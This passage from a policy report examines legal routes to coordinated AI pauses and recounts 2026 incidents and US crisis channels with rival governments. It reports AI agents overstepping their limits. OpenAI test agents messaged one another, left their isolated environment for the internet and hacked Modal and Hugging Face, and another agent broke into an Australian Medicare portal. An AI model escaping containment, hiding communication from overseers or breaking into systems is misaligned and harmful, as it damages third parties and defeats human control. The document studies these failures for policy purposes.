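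A pause agreement resembles a cartel because both have to stop their members from cheating. An oil producer in a cartel can profit from the others' restraint by secretly pumping more. Cartels therefore monitor production and punish cheats, much as the two laboratories in the earlier example might need inspectors and fines. A judge would have to look at the companies' purpose to tell a pause from a cartel, but under the per se rule a good purpose is no defence.

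Companies could lower the legal risk by pausing without a contract or penalties. This would work nearly as well if each company only needed reliable confirmation that its rivals had stopped, which an independent evaluator could publish. But a company that would gain more by continuing while its rivals paused needs a penalty to deter it, and that requires a contract or a law. Antitrust law therefore obstructs a pause most when companies have the strongest incentive to cheat.

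### Whether safety is a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Companies may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has already decided that question.

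A pause would face this objection even under the rule of reason. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing lost competition against safety. This expert also worries that once safety counts, companies will ask for other social goals to count too.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic, widely spread, and borne mostly by people who are not party to any transaction. A client who wants a safer bridge can pay for a better engineer, but someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to cause never chose the model. Competition for customers therefore gives developers little reason to protect that person.

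The argument about third parties is a good one about markets but would be weaker in court. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the 1978 opinion mentioned cars, drugs and aircraft parts as products that can harm the public at large. The Court still refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Lawyers for the AI companies would have to argue that the danger from AI is large enough to justify one. A judge might accept this during an obvious emergency, but no lawyer could promise it beforehand. The argument is more useful for persuading Congress to change the law.

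A narrower defence, that the pause is a product standard, seems more promising. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to product standards that industry bodies set through fair procedures. A six-month halt to all training looks less like a product standard than a pause that begins when a model fails a published test, covers only similar models and ends when they pass. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts suggests using a standard-setting organisation for this reason. The defence would be weaker if the largest companies wrote the test themselves.

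### Ways to make a pause lawful

| Route | Who acts | What the companies gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | A general idea of what the agencies will tolerate | Courts, states and private plaintiffs can disagree |
| Advance review letter | Either agency | The agency's view of one particular plan | Others can still sue |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president or a delegate, with the attorney general | A legal defence for carrying out an approved plan | The government has to sponsor it |
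| Narrow exemption | Congress | Whatever protection Congress writes | Slow, and open to lobbying |
| Legal mandate | Congress, or a regulator it empowers | No need for an agreement | Slow, and hard to design |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into what new guidance should cover. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked them for clear safe harbours, or conditions under which a company knows it is safe from enforcement, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center also favoured collaboration, but proposed checking whether it is likely to restrict output, suppress innovation or cause other harms. A pause would restrict output and suppress innovation by design, so even favourable guidelines might not protect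 it unless they mentioned pauses explicitly. Felstead wants the guidelines to state when a pause would come under the rule of reason. In mid-November, most experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance.

Several of these experts recommended review letters. A company describes its plan, and the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. One expert stressed that the replies would have to be prompt. Quick replies are possible, since both agencies promised in 2020 to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days. But a week is too long for an emergency halt, so companies would do better to submit the plan in advance. Even a favourable letter would not stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

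The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president or a delegate approve voluntary agreements among companies when conditions may threaten national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A company that follows the approved plan then has a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. This part of the Act is permanent, unlike most of the rest. It does not require companies to produce more, so an agreement to stop might qualify, though presidents have used it mainly for supplies and shipping. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency completed an agreement on medical supplies about three months after announcing the first meeting, so an AI agreement would have to exist before the emergency and specify what would trigger a pause.

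Congress could also pass a narrow exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. Its older law on joint research would not help much, because it generally excludes agreements to restrict a partner's other research. An exemption for pauses could apply only after a failed test and require an outside auditor and an expiry date. Most of the Chamber's experts distrusted Congress with this task, and one preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it when the technology changes.

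Felstead considers a legal mandate the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei proposed legislation of this kind in November. An order to each company under a law like the FRONTIER Act would have the same advantage of not requiring any company to get its rivals' consent.

Informal encouragement from officials does not give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their joint buying programme, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September would therefore be a poor defence for a separate agreement to pause.

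European Union law poses similar problems. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Companies can defend an agreement that brings technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, but they have to assess for themselves whether it qualifies. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards among competitors covers sustainability. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions. An American waiver would not protect the same companies in Europe.

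### The dispute over a waiver

In September, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated safety talks between laboratories "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such a waiver would let the companies discuss dangers and perhaps draft a plan, but it would not clearly cover an agreement to slow down.

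Altman thought OpenAI could begin without a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is convincing for outside evaluators, published test results and a company's own decision to stop, but much less so for a binding pause.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss). In an emergency, the injunction could matter more than the money because it could end a pause.

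The complaint, which contains no leaked documents, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that OpenAI's joint work with its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

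The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement rather than a shared opinion, and it was unclear in September whether the executives meant the same thing by "slow". METR's later finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models faster than before also makes it harder to prove that customers lost anything. American law generally protects companies' right to ask the government for regulation or an exemption, and the plaintiffs do not object to such requests. But the suit may still do harm, because it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the public promises that would help rivals trust one another.

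The Trump administration was unsympathetic to the waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because new rules could protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes what companies sought from Congress and regulators as a broad exemption, unlike Amodei's narrow waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

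Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he calls the plan "a cartel by any other name" and gives two precedents. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit rating firms official status without publishing how others could earn it. The firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. In 1985, European carmakers won an antitrust exemption after arguing that safety required them to control who sold and serviced their cars.

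The rating firms are a useful warning about approved evaluators, though METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. The car exemption is a weaker comparison, because it covered contracts between manufacturers and dealers rather than an agreement among rivals. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere would have to follow rules that larger competitors had helped to write, but that is also why the objection deserves an answer. The Defense Production Act provides part of one. It requires a federal official to chair the meetings, keep a full transcript and generally admit anyone with an interest, although the official can close a meeting that deals with sensitive information. A smaller developer could then at least see how the rules came about and object before they took effect.

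## How companies and governments handled the AI incidents of 2026

When the first serious AI incidents occurred in 2026, most of the schemes, plans and bills for handling them were still proposals, so companies and officials had to use the contacts and powers they already had. In June, the US government caused two Anthropic models to be withdrawn worldwide over a suspected flaw. The same month, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In November, Anthropic published a new attack on a type of encryption after experts had assessed it.

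### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A warning, reportedly from Amazon, about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5 led to the June order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House. According to David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein summarises, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply with Commerce's export letter, which arrived on June 12.

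CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the US Commerce Department had not ordered a general shutdown. The department's limit on foreign nationals led to a general shutdown because nobody could check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people in 90 minutes.

It is unclear whether officials expected this. Before the next emergency, they could ask each developer what it can switch off separately, such as one country, one customer or one function, and how long each would take. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality.

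The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, had little obvious reason to raise a false alarm. If Sacks is right, officials also tried asking before they turned to export law. He accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." If the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said, leaving the model online over the weekend would have given attackers two more days to use it, whereas Commerce could reverse a mistaken shutdown.

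If Anthropic was right that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, agreed with Anthropic. According to Peak of Trending's blog post *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026), she is the only outside expert who read Amazon's report, and she concluded that no jailbreak had occurred and that the technique "cannot meaningfully be fixed."

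Her opinion deserves some weight, since she helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls on software and other goods with military uses. But Anthropic chose to show her the report, and no expert chosen by the government has answered her in public. Her point about fixing the technique could also support either side. If nobody can fix the flaw, the administration asked for something impossible, but the flaw could still be dangerous.

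Just Security notes that in January 2025 President Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' adversarial tests. If the scheme had been kept, officials might have been better placed to judge the dispute, because they could have compared results from several companies to check whether Fable 5 was really more dangerous than its competitors.

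The order also hurt allied governments, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the move "baffling", because the same administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China. A week earlier, the administration had issued a memorandum demanding that no company be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, yet the order made Anthropic do much the same to American allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country in the allies' position could be "unplugged overnight". The United States would need the same allies to cooperate in a coordinated pause, and they have now seen how suddenly it can act. Any plan for withdrawing a model that allied governments use should include calling them early in the process.

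The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. One condition was that Anthropic address security risks proactively, but a promise about future conduct is weaker than a test showing that the bypass no longer works. According to Rozenshtein, both sides had wanted a quick settlement, and the government wanted one because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Halting any popular model will probably create similar pressure, so it is safer to set the condition for restarting it before the halt begins. Outside scrutiny came too late to influence this halt, as senators sent a letter about the order on August 3, almost five weeks after it had ended.

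### How Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents

In June, officials stopped a model because of what it might help people do. In July, OpenAI's models caused damage that no one had directed them to cause. The company that first noticed did not know whose models they were.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning to late May, when an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The next day, the security team opened an incident, removed the access the agents had gained and rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages. The leaders handling the incident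 did not know what the messages meant, because the significance of the May observation had not reached them.

OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. This small pause failed because OpenAI ended it after the security team had repaired the service and closed a known route, but before the team had established why the agents had been there. The necessary information was inside the company, so an outside evaluator or a government hotline would have helped only if someone on the internal team had thought to contact one.

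Over the next five days, the agents broke into an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that the company had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible.

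OpenAI noticed three days later, when its monitoring detected unusual activity on its own network, which the agents had also been attacking. It connected this to Hugging Face on July 20, notified the company and publicly admitted its involvement on July 21. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who similarly say OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

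Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but only the agents' developer could switch them off. The agents therefore remained active for at least three days after Hugging Face had publicly described the attack. A shared channel for victims to ask every frontier developer to check its own systems might have shortened the delay. The information-sharing centre in the American AI Action Plan could provide one, as long as developers had to answer within hours.

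On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests. It later isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in August that it had paused only some aspects of training. *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (eWeek, 2026) adds that the two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks, and that OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run.

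OpenAI chose these measures itself, and the breach was one of two reasons for them. The other was preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety policy, as tbreak reports, citing the BBC. OpenAI used the two weeks to expand its monitoring and safety checks. The condition for restarting the largest training run was stricter, because OpenAI wanted to complete smaller runs and evaluate the results first. Restarting this way is sensible because each step gives researchers a chance to see a problem before it grows, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the smaller runs had gone well enough.

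For several weeks, outsiders learned more from Hugging Face, the victim, than from OpenAI, the developer. By late July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, 36 days after its first admission. The security firm CrowdStrike had advised on the investigation, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent study of the models' behaviour the same day.

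A careful investigation takes time, but other developers could have used some of the findings earlier. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from this group. The agents rarely gave up, so they kept trying riskier methods. Another laboratory could have used these findings the same afternoon to remove impossible tasks or give its agents a safe way to stop. OpenAI warned that many other models would soon have similar abilities, which is a good reason to share preliminary findings privately within days.

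### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister

On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice for Australian organisations that used the Hugging Face breach as an example. At the time, nobody in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of the government's websites five weeks earlier.

Someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. In November, the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)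 compiled a timeline from them.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
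| September 15 | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cyber officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of it | 92 |
| September 24 | The public learns of it | 97 |

Of the 92 days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, about a month passed between that record and the email, and nine days passed inside the Australian government. A hotline or a preparedness office, which Wasil and colleagues recommend, could have shortened the nine days and might have encouraged OpenAI to report the breach sooner. Only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days.

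OpenAI's delay after August 12 is harder to excuse. The company found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it may have needed time to work out what the agent had done. Still, a short warning would have let Services Australia fix the vulnerability while the review continued. OpenAI took at least 29 days, almost twice California's usual limit for critical safety incidents. But even if the breach had met that law's definition, OpenAI would have reported it to California's emergency office, not to the Australian government. A developer whose model causes harm abroad also needs to know whom to contact there.

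OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. and described a "security vulnerability", although it also explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read internal files. The agency's staff handled it like any other report of a software flaw. They found the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later, started checking the report after the weekend and confirmed it the following day. Although this is quite fast for a tip from a stranger, it is slow for a report that a foreign company's AI has entered a government system.

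Services Australia has also been slow to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency reported 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them. Those delays concerned a different duty, but they suggest that a government cannot count on prompt reporting just because the law requires it.

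By September, there was little left to stop in the Medicare hack. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent kept access to the server or read patient records, and Services Australia repaired the flaw without needing emergency powers. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) adds that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

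The emails also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. In the end, Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations. He also complained to Sam Altman about the delay, which Albanese thought had been "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. If the government and OpenAI had agreed in advance on when a company may go public, officials could have spent that time on the investigation.

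### A review that was ready on the day

By contrast, experts had time to prepare for the lattice results of November 30. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points. It is the leading way to build encryption that a future quantum computer could not break, and the new American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on it. A practical attack on them would have disrupted a worldwide effort to replace older encryption.

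Anthropic gave its results to several cryptographers on November 16, 2026, and published them on November 30. The same day, an expert panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG found that the new quantum attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. It expected the attack to improve, so it recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support. It also advised everyone to continue moving to these standards, because the older systems are easier for a quantum computer to break.

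Three days later, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It asked organisations to speed up their planned transition, but nobody had to withdraw or halt anything.

This was possible because NIST's long process for choosing new standards had already brought together people who knew the mathematics, and because organisations had migration plans they could accelerate. Cryptographers' custom of showing a discovery to those affected before publishing it also helped. Anthropic had used an existing channel in July, when its model weakened HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company announced the attack on a NIST forum the same day. The expected work to recover a key in HAWK's smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers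 withdrew the proposal the next day.

The panel was newer and less well prepared. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found that its website listed 21 members, all serving in a personal capacity, and had a statement marked "Forthcoming". The website had no information on how the group would choose incidents or publish findings, or on whether it had any formal authority. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, had drawn attention to the site on social media and then had to explain that the group was not Anthropic's.

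During a weekend of rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase felt it necessary to tell customers that it knew of no immediate practical threat. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, notes the irony that people took the creation of a group for calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe. A panel can easily avoid this problem by introducing itself in a quiet month and publishing its procedures, so that people have less reason to read anything into its existence when a real case arrives.

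An AI emergency would usually be harder to review than this. Independent experts can check a mathematical proof line by line and get the same result, but a model's behaviour may depend on how someone tests it, and outsiders often cannot run the model at all. The cryptographers also had two weeks, and the answer was harmless. Still, when there is time, it seems worth following the same sequence of sharing the evidence privately with people who can judge it, then publishing their assessment together with the news.

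### The unpublished findings and a reported pause

That same week, the US government was handling a second, more serious set of cryptographic discoveries that were mostly secret. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

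In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect the new standards. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were also planning to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

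People who needed to know whether their systems were safe learned much less from this than from the lattice review. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST's stated confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work. Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected algorithms, and Soghoian understands that the experts who know have to keep quiet. Outsiders therefore tried to identify the algorithms from hints in the official guidance. He fears a rushed worldwide upgrade that could itself take important systems offline.

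Some of this secrecy is justified because naming the weak algorithm would show attackers where to look before defenders had replaced it. But the government could have let a panel like CIRG examine the findings in confidence and publish a general judgement of how urgent the problem was. The public would then have heard from someone other than the companies and an intelligence agency.

The NSA may also have arranged a pause. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Reuters via The Jerusalem Post, December 7). One said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it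 a first look at significant findings. On December 8, the agency disputed the reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If the Reuters account is right, three rivals stopped the same kind of research at about the same time, which comes closer to a coordinated pause than anything else in 2026. It was probably easier than a general pause because it covered one narrow field that earns the companies little money directly, and because each company only had to satisfy the NSA, without negotiating with its competitors. The companies also seem to have accepted the government's authority here. Altman said that encryption was a special case because of the government's strong interest, and that the government was right to decide how the work proceeds and who sees the results.

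Nobody has published most of what a well-defined pause needs, including a trigger, an end date, a condition for restarting, and a way for each company to confirm that the others have stopped. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The NSA is also an awkward choice of judge because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and could have its own uses for an undisclosed weakness.

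Soghoian thinks that telling AI laboratories to stop this research is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their statement that laboratories outside the United States also do research, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This argument is compatible with a short pause to protect vulnerable systems, but during an indefinite pause the next weakness would be found by someone who may not report it.

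### How much the cases can prove

| Case | Who noticed first | Who learned of it, and when | Power used | What stopped | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A tester, reportedly at Amazon | The White House, by June 12 | Export-control letter | Both models, worldwide | Anthropic's commitments to Commerce, June 30 |
| Hugging Face | The victim | Law enforcement and the public, by July 16; the source became public on July 21 | None known | OpenAI's tests, some training for two weeks and its largest planned run | OpenAI's own checks, with smaller runs before the largest |
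| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | Services Australia, September 10; the prime minister's office, September 19 | None known | Nothing, as the intrusion was over | Not applicable |
| Lattice results | Anthropic | Several cryptographers, November 16; the public, November 30 | None | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Unpublished weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI | The US government, on an unknown date; the public, December 2 | Reported NSA request | Reportedly, cryptography research at three companies | Not public |

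These five cases show that a government can force a leading model offline within hours, and that a developer can stop some of its training without waiting for its rivals. But we can't estimate from them how often institutions succeed or fail. For example, OpenAI was late to detect both breaches by its agents. If it normally caught 60% of such breaches promptly, two late detections in a row would still happen 16% of the time. The chance of seeing such a pair is even higher, because breaches that a company catches early are less likely to make the news.

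Which incidents become public also depends heavily on which companies look for problems and publish them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched old records. A competitor that never searched would have a cleaner public record and might be less safe. Comparing developers by their number of known incidents would therefore be misleading, and it would discourage them from looking.

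Some parts of the evidence are much firmer than others. The Australian documents are emails and messages from the time, and a minister released them at a senator's request even though they embarrassed the government. For the Hugging Face breach, readers can compare OpenAI's account with reports by the victim and outside researchers. The June order is harder to assess because the main technical question depends on a report the public has not seen. The evidence for the NSA pause comes mostly from anonymous sources.

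The failures are probably more likely than the successes to recur in a larger emergency. None of these cases involved a system that its developer could no longer switch off, or a rival government that had to agree to a halt. Even in Australia, where the company responsible had written to officials and offered a briefing, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In a more dangerous case, more agencies would need the news, and they would have less time to pass it on.

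## Emergency channels between rival governments

News of the Medicare breach took 83 days to reach the government of Australia, an American ally. If the agent had broken into a Chinese health server instead, officials in Beijing might have found the intrusion themselves, traced it to the United States and taken it for an attack. Rivals who want to avoid that, or to halt AI systems together, need to exchange messages quickly and have some reason to believe them. The United States has tried to arrange this with both the Soviet Union and China, and had much better results with the Soviet Union.

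### The missile crisis and the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev negotiated mostly through their embassies. Khrushchev's letter of October 26, which proposed a way to end the crisis, took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. A second, harsher message arrived before Kennedy had answered the first. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled that the embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. On October 28, Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the missiles over Radio Moscow, because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic note.

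On June 20, 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which opened at the end of August. It was a teletype, although it is often imagined as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which left time for translation and thought. The agreement specified the cable route and a radio backup, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators exchanged test messages every hour.

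Even so, when the first crisis came in June 1967, with the outbreak of war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the American terminal was in the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled having to get the line extended to the White House on the morning the war began. The leaders then exchanged about 20 messages in a few days. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to help it. This removed a possible reason for alarm without requiring anything of the Soviet Union.

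The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years and had sometimes collided. The agreement banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, set common signals and required notice of dangerous exercises. The navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them. These meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped. Serious incidents became less common, although better relations in the early 1970s may partly explain that. The agreement probably lasted because it did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail.

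In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange arms control notices around the clock using short messages in fixed formats. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) considers them a possible model for AI. Al-Sayed thinks agreeing on a format could force governments to start thinking about technical and procedural questions they might otherwise put off.

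### Calls that China did not take

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials telephoned Chinese officials for hours without getting an answer, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The two countries had signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, but it mainly provided for meetings. It did not give commanders detailed rules like those in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, or establish a phone line that officials were required to answer.

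By February 2023, the United States and China had a telephone link between their defence ministries. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

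In 2001, the officials who could be reached probably had no authority to talk before their leaders had settled on a position. In 2023, the leaders seem to have decided against talking. Better equipment would not have solved either problem. A common explanation for the 2023 decision is that Beijing thinks crisis lines make American patrols near its coast safer, and so more frequent. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since a government that feels threatened by its rival's progress may not want to make the rival's accidents less damaging.

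A channel needs a duty officer who is allowed to acknowledge a message before the leadership has agreed on a reply. Both sides must also agree on what terms such as "incident" and "contained" mean. Routine messages matter too, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. People who exchange messages every week will notice at once if the other side goes quiet. These measures cannot force a government to answer, but they make it less likely that its silence has an innocent explanation.

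### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, but no regular series of meetings followed. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that on September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

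ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". The two terms probably mean the same thing. But if American officials came to use "SI" only for the most advanced models, the two sides could disagree about whether an accident with an ordinary chatbot required a notice.

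An accident of that kind had reportedly already happened. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on what the two sides discussed, retells a CNN report from September 18. In the spring, an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. The commentary suggests that this near miss led to the talks held two days after CNN's report, but neither government has linked them. A line to Beijing might not have helped much, because American officials would have had little reason to believe a Chinese denial, and checking the chatbot's work was quicker and more reliable.

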